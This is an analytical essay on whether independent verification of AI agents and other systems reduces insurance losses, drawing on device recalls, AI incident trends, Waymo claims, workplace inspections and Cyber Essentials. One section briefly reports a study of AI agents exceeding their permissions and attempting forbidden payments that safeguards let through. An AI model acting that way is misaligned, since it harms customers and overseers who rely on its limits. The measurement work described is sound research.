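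The agents also need to do similar work. An agent that can pay out $500 will cause more incidents than one that only tells customers when the shop opens, whether or not either is verified. If the insurer compares claims instead of incidents, the policies must be similar too, because a shop that pays the first $10,000 of every loss itself will make fewer claims than one that pays the first $1,000.

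The hardest condition to meet is that both groups are equally likely to notice a failure. AIUC-1 requires logs and quarterly tests, so a certified shop probably finds more of its agent's mistakes. In this invented example, the certified agents fail half as often but appear to fail a third more often:

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures per million conversations | 100 | 200 |
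| Share that the shop notices | 80% | 30% |
| Failures on record | 80 | 60 |

Trout and colleagues found that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish on banned accounts and harmful content can rise just because a company spends more on detection.

One remedy is to record how each incident was detected. AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common classification of incidents that includes the detection channel and the time to detection. An insurer could then compare only the incidents that customers reported, whose number depends much less on the shop's software. Good monitoring would still reduce that number if it caught mistakes before customers did, but certified shops should get credit for that reduction because it reflects prevented harm.

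### Careful companies or useful checks?

Even a fair comparison wouldn't explain why certified agents had fewer incidents. Safer operators may be the ones that seek verification (a selection effect), or verification may lead to changes that make the systems safer (a prevention effect).

Suppose a group of companies all handle the same number of conversations. Careful companies have one incident per million conversations, and careless ones have three. Of 100 certified companies, 80 are careful, compared with 20 of 100 uncertified companies.

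| | Certified | Uncertified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check changes nothing | 1.4 | 2.6 | 46% fewer |
| The check brings careless shops down from three incidents to two | 1.2 | 2.6 | 54% fewer |

An insurer would see only one of these rows and wouldn't know which. This hardly matters for setting a price, because certified shops are much cheaper to insure in both cases. But most of the 54% difference in incidents existed before the verifier arrived, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the whole difference as the effect of certification.

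Selection would start to matter to the insurer if certification became compulsory. Careless shops would then have to get a certificate too, and if the check changed nothing, the average for certified shops would rise from 1.4 incidents to 2. An insurer still charging for 1.4 would collect 30% too little. Selection can also make the certified group worse than average, as it did with website privacy seals.

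Incident records from before the check would help to separate selection from prevention. If the certified shops already had few incidents the year before, that suggests selection, and if their incidents fell afterwards, that suggests prevention. Either inference could be wrong, though. A shop that normally has two incidents a year might have five in a bad year, buy a certificate in response, and then return to two even if the check had no effect. Better logging can also make recorded incidents rise just after a check that reduced the actual number.

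### How many systems would it take?

An earlier section used the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate of a single system. Comparing verified systems with unverified ones requires a different calculation, and the result is discouraging.

Suppose 2% of unverified systems have a serious incident each year, and verification halves that to 1%. A study should have a good chance of detecting the difference, conventionally 80% (its power). It should also have only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there isn't one (its significance level). The standard formula for the number of systems in each group is:

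n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 2% and 1%:

n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The study would therefore need about 4,600 systems, split evenly between the two groups, with about 46 incidents expected among the unverified systems and 23 among the verified ones. With only 100 systems in each group, the expected numbers would be two and one. The verified group would then have at least as many incidents as the unverified group about 39% of the time, even though verification halves the risk.

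The number needed depends heavily on how common incidents are and how much verification reduces them.

| Systems with an incident each year | Systems needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% falls to 10% | 200 |
| 2% falls to 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% falls to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% falls to 0.1% | 23,500 |

A study could instead follow nearly 800 systems per group for three years, but the systems would change a great deal in that time. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but a faulty update to a shared model could cause incidents in dozens of systems at once. To allow for this, the study would need more systems, and they should run on several models.

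A study of small mistakes needs much less data. If certified agents make a wrong payment in 0.05% of conversations and uncertified ones in 0.1%, the same formula gives 47,000 conversations per group, about a quarter of what the shop in the worked price handles in a year. Those conversations would have to come from many shops, or the study would only compare one shop with another. Somebody would also have to grade them all the same way. A study of small mistakes wouldn't show whether certified agents are less likely to leak thousands of private records.

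### What certifiers and insurers have published

AIUC should be able to produce some figures on incidents. At its launch, Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk and that "we're going to be tracking, where does it go wrong". AIUC doesn't appear to have published any claims or incident rates for certified agents since. Its own customers may not be enough for a comparison because they hold its certificate, so it would need data from an insurer that also covers agents without the certificate.

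No claims figures for Munich Re's aiSure seem to be public. Munich Re tests the models it insures, so it has no unverified group to compare them with, but it could still report whether the models that did best in its tests led to the fewest payouts. Armilla, which doesn't seem to have published a loss ratio, could do the same.

No one appears to have compared incidents at organisations with and without ISO 42001 certification. Such a comparison would be difficult because two certified organisations may run completely different systems.

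Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before they use an automated tool to screen candidates, and to publish a summary. The summaries compare how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and ethnic group, but they don't include how many rejected candidates complained or sued. No published study seems to have compared complaints about audited and unaudited tools. Because the audit is compulsory, any employers in the city with unaudited tools are breaking the law, and they probably differ from the others in other ways too. It might be fairer to compare employers who use audited tools with similar employers in other cities.

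There is no finding either way on whether verified AI systems have fewer incidents. The lack of published figures isn't strong evidence of failure, because most of these programmes are young and have few claims, and insurers usually keep loss data private. But a certifier with impressive figures would have a commercial reason to publish them.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices come closest to providing a test because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, such as software that interprets medical scans, and a record of recalls. Most of these devices reached the market by the 510(k) route, which doesn't require the manufacturer to test the device on patients first. Some manufacturers report a clinical study anyway, so researchers can compare devices with and without one.

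In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

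Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty, and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020. The odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled, so when recalls are rare, an odds ratio of 2.8 means that a recall is almost 2.8 times as likely.

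*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker relationship in a similar set of devices. Devices whose records lacked information about a clinical study had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study. The hazard ratio compares how quickly manufacturers recall the devices still on the market. Its 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The paper still describes the risk as higher because it used a less strict standard, an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1.

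| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Records end | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Outcome | Any recall | Time until recall |
| Devices compared with those that had a study | No reported validation | Missing information about a study |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

Three extra months and 47 extra devices seem unlikely to explain all 17 extra recalled devices, so the two teams probably also matched recalls to devices in different ways. The difference in outcome probably matters less than it might seem, because odds ratios and hazard ratios are usually close when an event is rare.

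The statistical model seems to explain most of the gap, since the two papers' results are nearly the same before any adjustment. In Ren and colleagues' raw data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a study, 7.2% of those with missing information, and 2.6% of those with a study. Combining the first two groups gives 30 recalls among 398 devices, against 13 among the 505 with a study, an odds ratio of about 3.1.

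The model then reduces that ratio in two ways. First, it assumes that most of its 30 or more variables have little effect on recalls and shrinks weakly supported estimates towards zero, which is a sensible precaution with only 43 recalled devices. Second, it adjusts for many other features of each device, including problems that users and manufacturers reported after the sale. But if poor validation causes problems that lead to recalls, adjusting for those problems removes part of poor validation's effect from the estimate.

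Other adjustments may correct a flaw in the higher estimate. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. If hardware makers are less likely to report a clinical study, some recalls that seem to come from missing validation were actually caused by faulty batteries and overheating. The true ratio may well lie between the two estimates, and their intervals overlap for most of that range.

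An insurer of medical AI can quickly check whether a manufacturer has reported a clinical study. Devices without a reported study have a recall rate of about 7.5%, compared with 2.6% for devices with one. This difference would help the insurer price recall insurance even if the studies themselves prevented no recalls.

*PROACTIVE-AI*, which describes a dashboard that predicts recalls, found that the number of patients in a device's clinical trials contributed more to the dashboard's predictions than any other factor. The paper presents this as agreement between two independent methods, but it used the dataset that Lee and colleagues had compiled, so the result doesn't count as a second confirmation.

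### From recalls to verified AI agents

These studies are much weaker evidence about independent verification, because neither recorded who did the validation. A device tested by its manufacturer counts the same as one tested by a university hospital that the manufacturer hired. "No reported validation" can also mean that a validation study exists but the public summary doesn't mention it.

The studies that do exist vary a lot in quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the data on the 903 devices. Only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study came with details of the study's design. According to HealthDay (2026), a later analysis of 1,357 authorised AI devices could link just 2.5%, or about 34, to a registered prospective trial, one that researchers plan before collecting the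 data. At a recall rate of 2.6%, about one of those 34 would be recalled, which is too few to show whether devices tested in rigorous trials are recalled less often than those tested in weak studies.

Recalls also differ from losses. A manufacturer might recall a device over a misprinted label that harmed nobody, while a missed tumour could lead to an expensive lawsuit and no recall. Manufacturers can also fix software through ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues left out unless they were labelled as recalls. A recall can even be a good sign if it means the company looks for faults and acts on them quickly.

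Scrutiny could have a large effect on recall rates. Companies listed on the stock market made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, about ten times as many recalls per device as other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Wider use could also explain the difference. If a listed company's typical device is used at ten times as many hospitals, its recall rate per patient would be no higher, and more doctors could notice a fault. The studies had no data on how often each device was used, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

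Selection is a problem here too. A manufacturer that pays for a clinical study probably also has more money, more experienced engineers and a better complaints department. Its devices might have had fewer recalls even without the study.

### The 80% fall in incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues' estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025 might seem to offer better news. It does at least divide incidents by use. They set both quantities to 1 in 2023 and estimated how far each had grown by 2025:

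incidents: 3.77

use: 19.26

incidents per unit of use: 3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

On this measure, a unit of use in 2025 produced 19.6% as many incidents as in 2023, a fall of 80.4%.

The incident figure is an average of four series: lawsuits over generative AI, two sets of disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports in the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories about AI failures. The use figure combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of messages they send, the amount of text that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending counts twice to balance the consumer measures.

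Trout and colleagues tested how much the result depends on any one series by leaving out each in turn, and the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. Of the 45 versions that left out one or two series, 44 showed a clear decline. In the other, which left out both the news reports and the lawsuits, the incident figure rose 146-fold. Trout and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to missing company data for 2023, which seems right, but it also shows how unreliable the company disclosures are.

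A fall in incidents relative to use is fairly believable, because use has grown so fast, but its size is much less certain. The incident figure mixes real harm with lawsuits that may fail and with content that a company removed before it hurt anyone. The use figure counts text that models generate while reasoning, and a model that writes ten times as much before answering doesn't create ten times as many chances to harm a customer. In the only comparison that used one company's data for both incidents and use, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%. The headline estimate implies a fall of about 56% a year.

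Even if the 80% were exact, an insurer could learn nothing from it about verification, because both figures combine verified and unverified systems. AIUC-1 didn't exist until 2025, so it is unlikely to have caused a decline that began in 2023. Better models, better safeguards and a shift towards easier uses could each explain the decline. Learning anything about certificates would require separate figures on incidents and use for systems with and without one.

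Incidents are hard to count even without separating verified systems from unverified ones. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But three of the 2025 entries each described large numbers of cases. When they counted cases instead of entries, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Three other entries described safety tests rather than conversations with people in distress.

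Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the question before counting anything. It should specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. For the shop, the question might be how many wrongful payments over $100 certified agents make per million refund requests in a year. Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving an estimate if the plausible answers differ by a factor of more than 100.

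### What incident reports leave out

Reports of individual incidents could fill some of the gaps, but they often lack the details an insurer needs. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 reports of AI agents exceeding their permissions, along with about a hundred safety evaluations. The incident reports often omitted whether the agent could have finished its task within its permissions, whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, or how long the incident went unnoticed. They rarely gave the number of forbidden actions the agent had tried before one succeeded.

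That last number matters a good deal. Bouke treats the chance of a harmful action as a product:

chance of a forbidden action taking effect = chance that the agent tries it × chance that the safeguards let it through

Suppose one shop's agent attempts a forbidden payment in 2% of conversations and the payment system lets 5% of the attempts through. Another shop's agent attempts one in only 0.1% of conversations, but nothing stops it. Both make a forbidden payment in 0.1% of conversations. The first shop needs a better-behaved agent and the second needs a working payment limit, but a report that describes only the completed payment doesn't show which problem a shop has.

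Nearly all of the 22 incidents happened during testing or training, and only one involved an agent in ordinary commercial use. The incidents show what agents can do, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a shop will make a claim. Bouke proposes a minimum list of facts for every incident report, but it leaves out how much people used the agent and whether anyone had independently verified it. Reports containing only those facts still couldn't show whether verification works.

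Reporting laws won't supply the missing figures soon. Mengesha and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and New York's will do the same from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports, so an AI agent that handles refunds for an ordinary shop falls outside nearly all of these rules.

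### Claims per mile

Self-driving cars provide a good example of how to measure losses. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims against its cars with claims against human drivers (Waymo, 2024). Its cars had covered 25.3 million miles without a driver. Human drivers would have been expected to cause 78 property damage claims and 26 bodily injury claims over that distance. Waymo had about nine property damage claims (88% fewer) and two bodily injury claims (92% fewer).

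The study has much of what the comparisons of AI agents lack. It counts claims, which are what an insurer pays for, and divides them by miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's earlier claims study adjusted the human figures for the postcodes where the cars drove, so that city driving wasn't compared with country driving. The 2024 study also made a stricter comparison with people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, and the reductions were 86% and 90%.

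This estimate is based on only two injury claims, though. Allowing for chance, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 claims, which would mean a reduction in injury claims of between 72% and 99%. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, nearly seven times as far as in the study, so an updated claims study could narrow that range considerably.

In an independent analysis of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). An American insurers' association still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers charge differently for automated miles, according to Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point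 to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026).

These studies compare machines with people, not verified machines with unverified ones, so they provide no evidence about verification. They also depend on mileage figures that only the company can provide. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. For the shop's agent, the equivalent of mileage is the number of refund requests it handles. The shop already has that number in its logs, and an insurer could make reporting it a condition of cover.

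## Has independent checking cut losses in older kinds of insurance?

Government safety inspections have reduced injuries at American workplaces, probably by 4% to 9%. This is some of the best evidence from older fields that a check can prevent losses. Much larger figures, such as the British government's claim that organisations with a cyber security certificate make 92% fewer insurance claims, come from comparisons that can't separate the effect of the check from existing differences between organisations that choose to be checked and those that don't.

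### Random workplace inspections

American employers buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays for medical care and lost wages when employees get hurt at work. Safety inspections could reduce those claims, but the effect is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than uninspected ones, so comparing the two groups can make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can make inspections look more useful than they are, because injuries usually fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector comes.

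From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones. The firms in each pair were in the same industry and region and had a similar number of employees.

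They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. If inspected firms went from ten injuries a year to 8.1 while uninspected firms went from ten to nine, this method would attribute only 0.9 prevented injuries, or 10%, to the inspections, rather than the whole fall of 1.9.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and make employers fill them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if real ones don't. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled. If a certified AI operator kept better logs than its competitors, comparisons of their recorded incidents would have the same problem.

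Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury claims cost 26% less. The 95% intervals, converted from the published logarithmic scale, are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. Costs may have fallen more than injuries because the inspections prevented the more serious accidents, but the intervals are wide enough that the two effects could be the same size. There was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The inspections didn't seem to put firms out of business, since 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the comparison firms had closed by 2006.

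According to Levine, claims at the firms in the study averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction is worth about $6,600 a year to an insurer. A comparable federal inspection cost the regulator about $3,400. An 8% reduction, the bottom of the interval, would still pay for that inspection in less than two years if the customer stayed with the same insurer. A private inspector might achieve less, though, because Cal/OSHA can order repairs and fine an employer that doesn't make them.

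Levine told Congress that the study was like a clinical trial, but the Department of Labor's review rated its causal evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they picked similar firms afterwards for comparison. Some of those may have been selected but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

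### A larger lottery

A later study of federal inspections had a proper control group because the regulator, OSHA, had used a lottery to choose among workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate. The same three researchers compared workplaces that were chosen with those that were not, among 13,251 that took part between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of inspection and the next three years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The researchers had committed in advance to treating this measure of injuries as the main one.

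That 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it chose. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 4%. Over the following three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not chosen, which made the two groups more alike. Dividing 3% by the 56-point difference in inspection rates gives about 5%, but this is rough because those additional inspections mostly came later.

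*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher figure for the same programme. It estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The longer period and a fuller adjustment for inspections in the control group probably explain much of the difference. An advantage of the smaller estimate is that the researchers chose the method before they saw the result.

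Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. That is encouraging for insurers, because predicting injuries is much easier than predicting how many a visit would prevent. An insurer could therefore choose where to inspect by identifying its worst risks.

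Inspections backed by penalties typically seem to have modest effects. A systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, concluded that enforcement appears to work more consistently than other approaches but to have smaller effects. None of these estimates includes accidents prevented by employers who feared an inspection but never had one, so the total benefit of an inspection programme could be larger.

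### Certified safety systems

AI certification is usually voluntary, unlike government workplace inspections. OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced, is a closer comparison. Like ISO 42001 for AI, it mainly covered an organisation's procedures, so a company could hold the certificate and still have a high injury rate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found a selection effect. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), a Bureau Veritas article about an earlier version of the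 research, reports that each additional injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard within two years. For the most serious cases, where an employee missed work, the chance was 36% lower.

The researchers then matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek a certificate, and compared how their injuries changed. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%. Based on the American study, an insurer could expect certified workplaces to be safer both because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification and because certification reduced injuries further.

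*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar ones that didn't. Two years before certification, the adopters already had 14% fewer severe accidents than the others. Three years after it, they had 15% fewer, so the gap had barely changed.

| | United States | Denmark |
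|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | About 300 | 805 |
| Outcome | All recorded injuries and illnesses | Severe accidents |
| Before certification | Workplaces with fewer cases more likely to apply | 14% fewer than others |
| After certification | A further 20% reduction | No clear further reduction |

Chance doesn't easily explain the disagreement. If certification had reduced severe accidents in Denmark by 20%, the adopters' accident rate should have fallen from 86% of the other workplaces' rate to about 69%. That is below the 95% interval for the relative rate three years after certification, which ran from 75% to 97%. The starting figure is uncertain too, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

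One possible explanation is that some of the benefit comes while a company prepares for certification, since it has to put its safety system in place before it can pass the audit. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that the 14% difference could reflect such improvements as well as selection. Two years is a long time to prepare, but a company that had decided to get certified might well have started by then. The same question arises with an AI developer that fixes its agent before applying. A comparison that starts on the date of the certificate would not count those repairs as a benefit of the check.

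The studies also measured different outcomes. A safety system might prevent many cuts and sprains without preventing the accidents that cause serious injury. But Dyreborg and colleagues found no decrease in all reportable accidents either, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. The American sample was also fairly small. It had roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which sells certification. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, wrote in 2022, two years before the Danish results appeared, that the American research "eliminates all doubt" about the value of these standards.

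The result from a Canadian programme falls between the two. British Columbia's public workplace insurer commissioned a study of firms with its Certificate of Recognition (COR). IWH's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* reports that certified firms had 12% to 17% fewer injuries that led to time off work, with the largest reductions in forestry and construction. There was no difference in claims that involved only medical costs. Christopher McLeod, who led the study, said its design couldn't show whether the programme had caused the reduction.

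The disagreement matters less to an insurer setting a price than to one that pays customers to get certified. Certified workplaces had fewer serious injuries in all three countries, so a certificate could justify a somewhat lower premium. An insurer that paid for certification would get its money back in the United States but possibly not in Denmark.

### The 92% figure

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic protections against online attacks: a firewall, secure device settings, limits on who can use which account, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could now prove that the scheme worked. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, she cited "recent insurance data" showing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim.

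The data came from the provider of the free cyber insurance that comes with the certificate, according to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. Anne W runs industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that oversees the scheme. The insurer is the British arm of AIG, and the policy pays up to £25,000, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. Anne W doesn't give the years covered, the number of claims or the comparison group.

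DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a report for the British technology department, says that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy and no certificate. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put the difference at 60% for small and medium-sized businesses.

| Published | Reduction for certified organisations | Their claims as a share of the uncertified rate |
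|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | 40% |
| 2023 | 80% | 20% |
| 2024 | 92% | 8% |

If these figures were comparable, the relative claim rate of certified organisations would have fallen fivefold in two years, although the five protections stayed basically the same. It seems more likely that the figures cover different groups or rest on so few claims that they vary a lot by chance. The 92% could be as imprecise as Waymo's reduction in injury claims, which rested on only two claims. But if the insurer received 200 claims where it expected 2,500, the plausible range would be only 91% to 93%. Without the counts, nobody outside the insurer can tell how precise the 92% is.

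The government has continued to use the number. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats it, with a footnote to the scheme's statistics and an NCSC web page. By then the wording had changed from organisations with a certificate to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", which is a different group. In a 2023 government survey, which the impact evaluation cites, 20% of businesses said they had all five protections, far more than have ever held the certificate.

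### Who was in the comparison?

The way organisations get this insurance could create a large difference in claims even if the certificate had no effect. Certified organisations receive the policy automatically and for free. Some may forget they have it, and others may have a larger cyber policy and claim on that instead, so they might make fewer claims on the free policy for each attack they suffer. An uncertified organisation with the same policy presumably had to choose it and pay for it, and organisations that expect trouble are more likely to do that.

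Certified organisations may also have been more careful from the start. In the impact evaluation, they thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five protections without the certificate. But 35% said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common main reason. A company that gets certified to win a contract isn't necessarily more careful than its competitors, though it may differ from them in size and type of work.

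The protections may well still prevent many attacks. A 2015 analysis by Such and colleagues, described in DSIT's evaluation, found that the five protections would have protected against 99% of 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized businesses, the protections fully dealt with 69% of 137 weaknesses and partly dealt with another 29%. These studies suggest that the protections work, but they don't show how often attackers would have used those weaknesses, or how much an independent check adds beyond installing the protections.

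### Self-assessment and hands-on testing

The scheme has two levels, and the difference between them matters for AI. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers questions about its own security, a board member signs the answers, and an outside assessor reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems, which is roughly like trying to make a shop's payment system pay $600 rather than only asking the shop whether the system has a $500 limit.

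The published insurance figures don't separate the two levels, but the number of certificates allows a rough calculation. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations had the basic certificate, and 9,905 of them, about 32%, also had Plus. Suppose the 92% figure covers both groups in those proportions. Certified organisations as a whole then have 8% of the uncertified claim rate. Even if the Plus holders made no claims at all, the claim rate for everyone else would be:

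8% / 0.68 = 12% of the uncertified rate

Organisations that nobody had tested would therefore still make about 88% fewer claims than uncertified ones, so hands-on testing can't be the main reason for the difference. The calculation could be off if the insured group has a different mix of certificates, which is possible because the bundled policy probably suits small organisations best. But the conclusion would change much only if Plus holders made up most of the insured group.

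Only 1.1% of applicants failed the basic check, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure about the scheme. An insurer can't learn much from a pass if almost everybody passes. The check could still help if applicants install missing protections before they submit their answers, and an online tool gives them a list of what to fix.

The best hint about Plus comes from St James's Place, a large British financial company that asked its network of more than 2,800 partner businesses to get the higher certificate. Its head of cyber security reports that security incidents fell by about 80%. Because the company asked the whole network, the fall is less likely to reflect careful businesses choosing to get certified. But the company didn't compare the network with a similar one over the same period, and it doesn't explain in the brochure how it counted incidents or what else it changed.

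### What the 2024 evaluation could measure

The impact evaluation didn't measure attacks or claims itself, which could have settled some of this. The researchers, from Pye Tait Consulting, explained that successful attacks may be rare and that organisations may be reluctant to disclose them. They instead surveyed 606 organisations that had or once had the certificate and 516 that had never had it, and interviewed 33 of the first group.

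Most of the results concern opinions. For example, 82% of certified organisations were confident that the protections had made them safer from common attacks. Organisations without the certificate were similarly confident in their own security, which the researchers interpret as probable overconfidence. That may be right, but it would make the certified organisations' confidence hard to rely on too.

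The two groups also weren't closely matched. The researchers weighted the survey so that both had a similar mix of sizes and locations, but lacked the means to match them in more detail. Certified organisations received the survey mainly through the firms that had certified them, and some of those firms may not have passed it on. The researchers considered surveying organisations before and after certification, which would have helped separate selection from prevention. They chose a quicker design, partly because waiting for the effects would have taken at least a year.

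When asked about using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% of certified organisations said they had noticed fewer cyber incidents, while 57% said it was too difficult to judge. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money when so few organisations had joined. Fewer than 1% of those eligible held a certificate.

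### The best quarter of cyber insurers

Differences in cyber insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, are also weak evidence that checking cuts losses. Some insurers scan their customers' systems for weaknesses and help to fix them. A much lower loss ratio among the best quarter of insurers doesn't by itself show that these checks work, because sorting insurers by their results always creates a best quarter, even if none of them has any skill.

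OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise workplaces with good safety systems, and members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But a workplace needs a below-average rate to join and stay in. In testimony, Levine imagines 100 firms that adopt the programme's methods even though the methods have no effect. Only the firms that happen to have a good year get in, so the members look safer than average, and their injuries seem to have fallen since they adopted the methods.

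The effect can be large. If each of the 100 firms expects ten injuries a year and the actual number varies by chance, about 46 will have nine or fewer. Those 46 will average 7.3 injuries, 27% below the expected number. If they were the programme's members, comparing them with non-members would suggest a large benefit even if the programme had no effect.

The same thing happens with insurers. Suppose 40 cyber insurers each expect 25 claims of equal cost and an average loss ratio of 60%. Chance alone will typically move the number of claims by about five in either direction. In an ordinary year, the results would look roughly like this:

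| | Average claims | Average loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best ten insurers | 19 | 45% |
| All 40 insurers | 25 | 60% |
| Worst ten insurers | 31 | 75% |

The gap of 30 percentage points comes entirely from luck. Chance can produce an even larger gap in real cyber insurance, where claims vary enormously in cost and one large ransomware attack can put a careful small insurer in the worst quarter.

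If the difference is only luck, this year's best ten should have an average loss ratio of about 60% next year. If they stay near 45% for several years, they are probably doing something different, but it needn't be loss control. An insurer that charges 50% more than its competitors for identical customers will have a loss ratio of 40% where theirs is 60%. An insurer might also exclude expensive types of attack, or be good at choosing safe customers. Skill at choosing customers would support the claim that checks help insurers tell good risks from bad, but it wouldn't show that anyone suffered fewer attacks.

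A better comparison would follow similar customers of the same insurer, some who received help and some who didn't, and count claims per customer so that premiums don't affect the result. The insurer would still have to explain why some customers received help, since those who accept advice may be more careful than those who ignore it.

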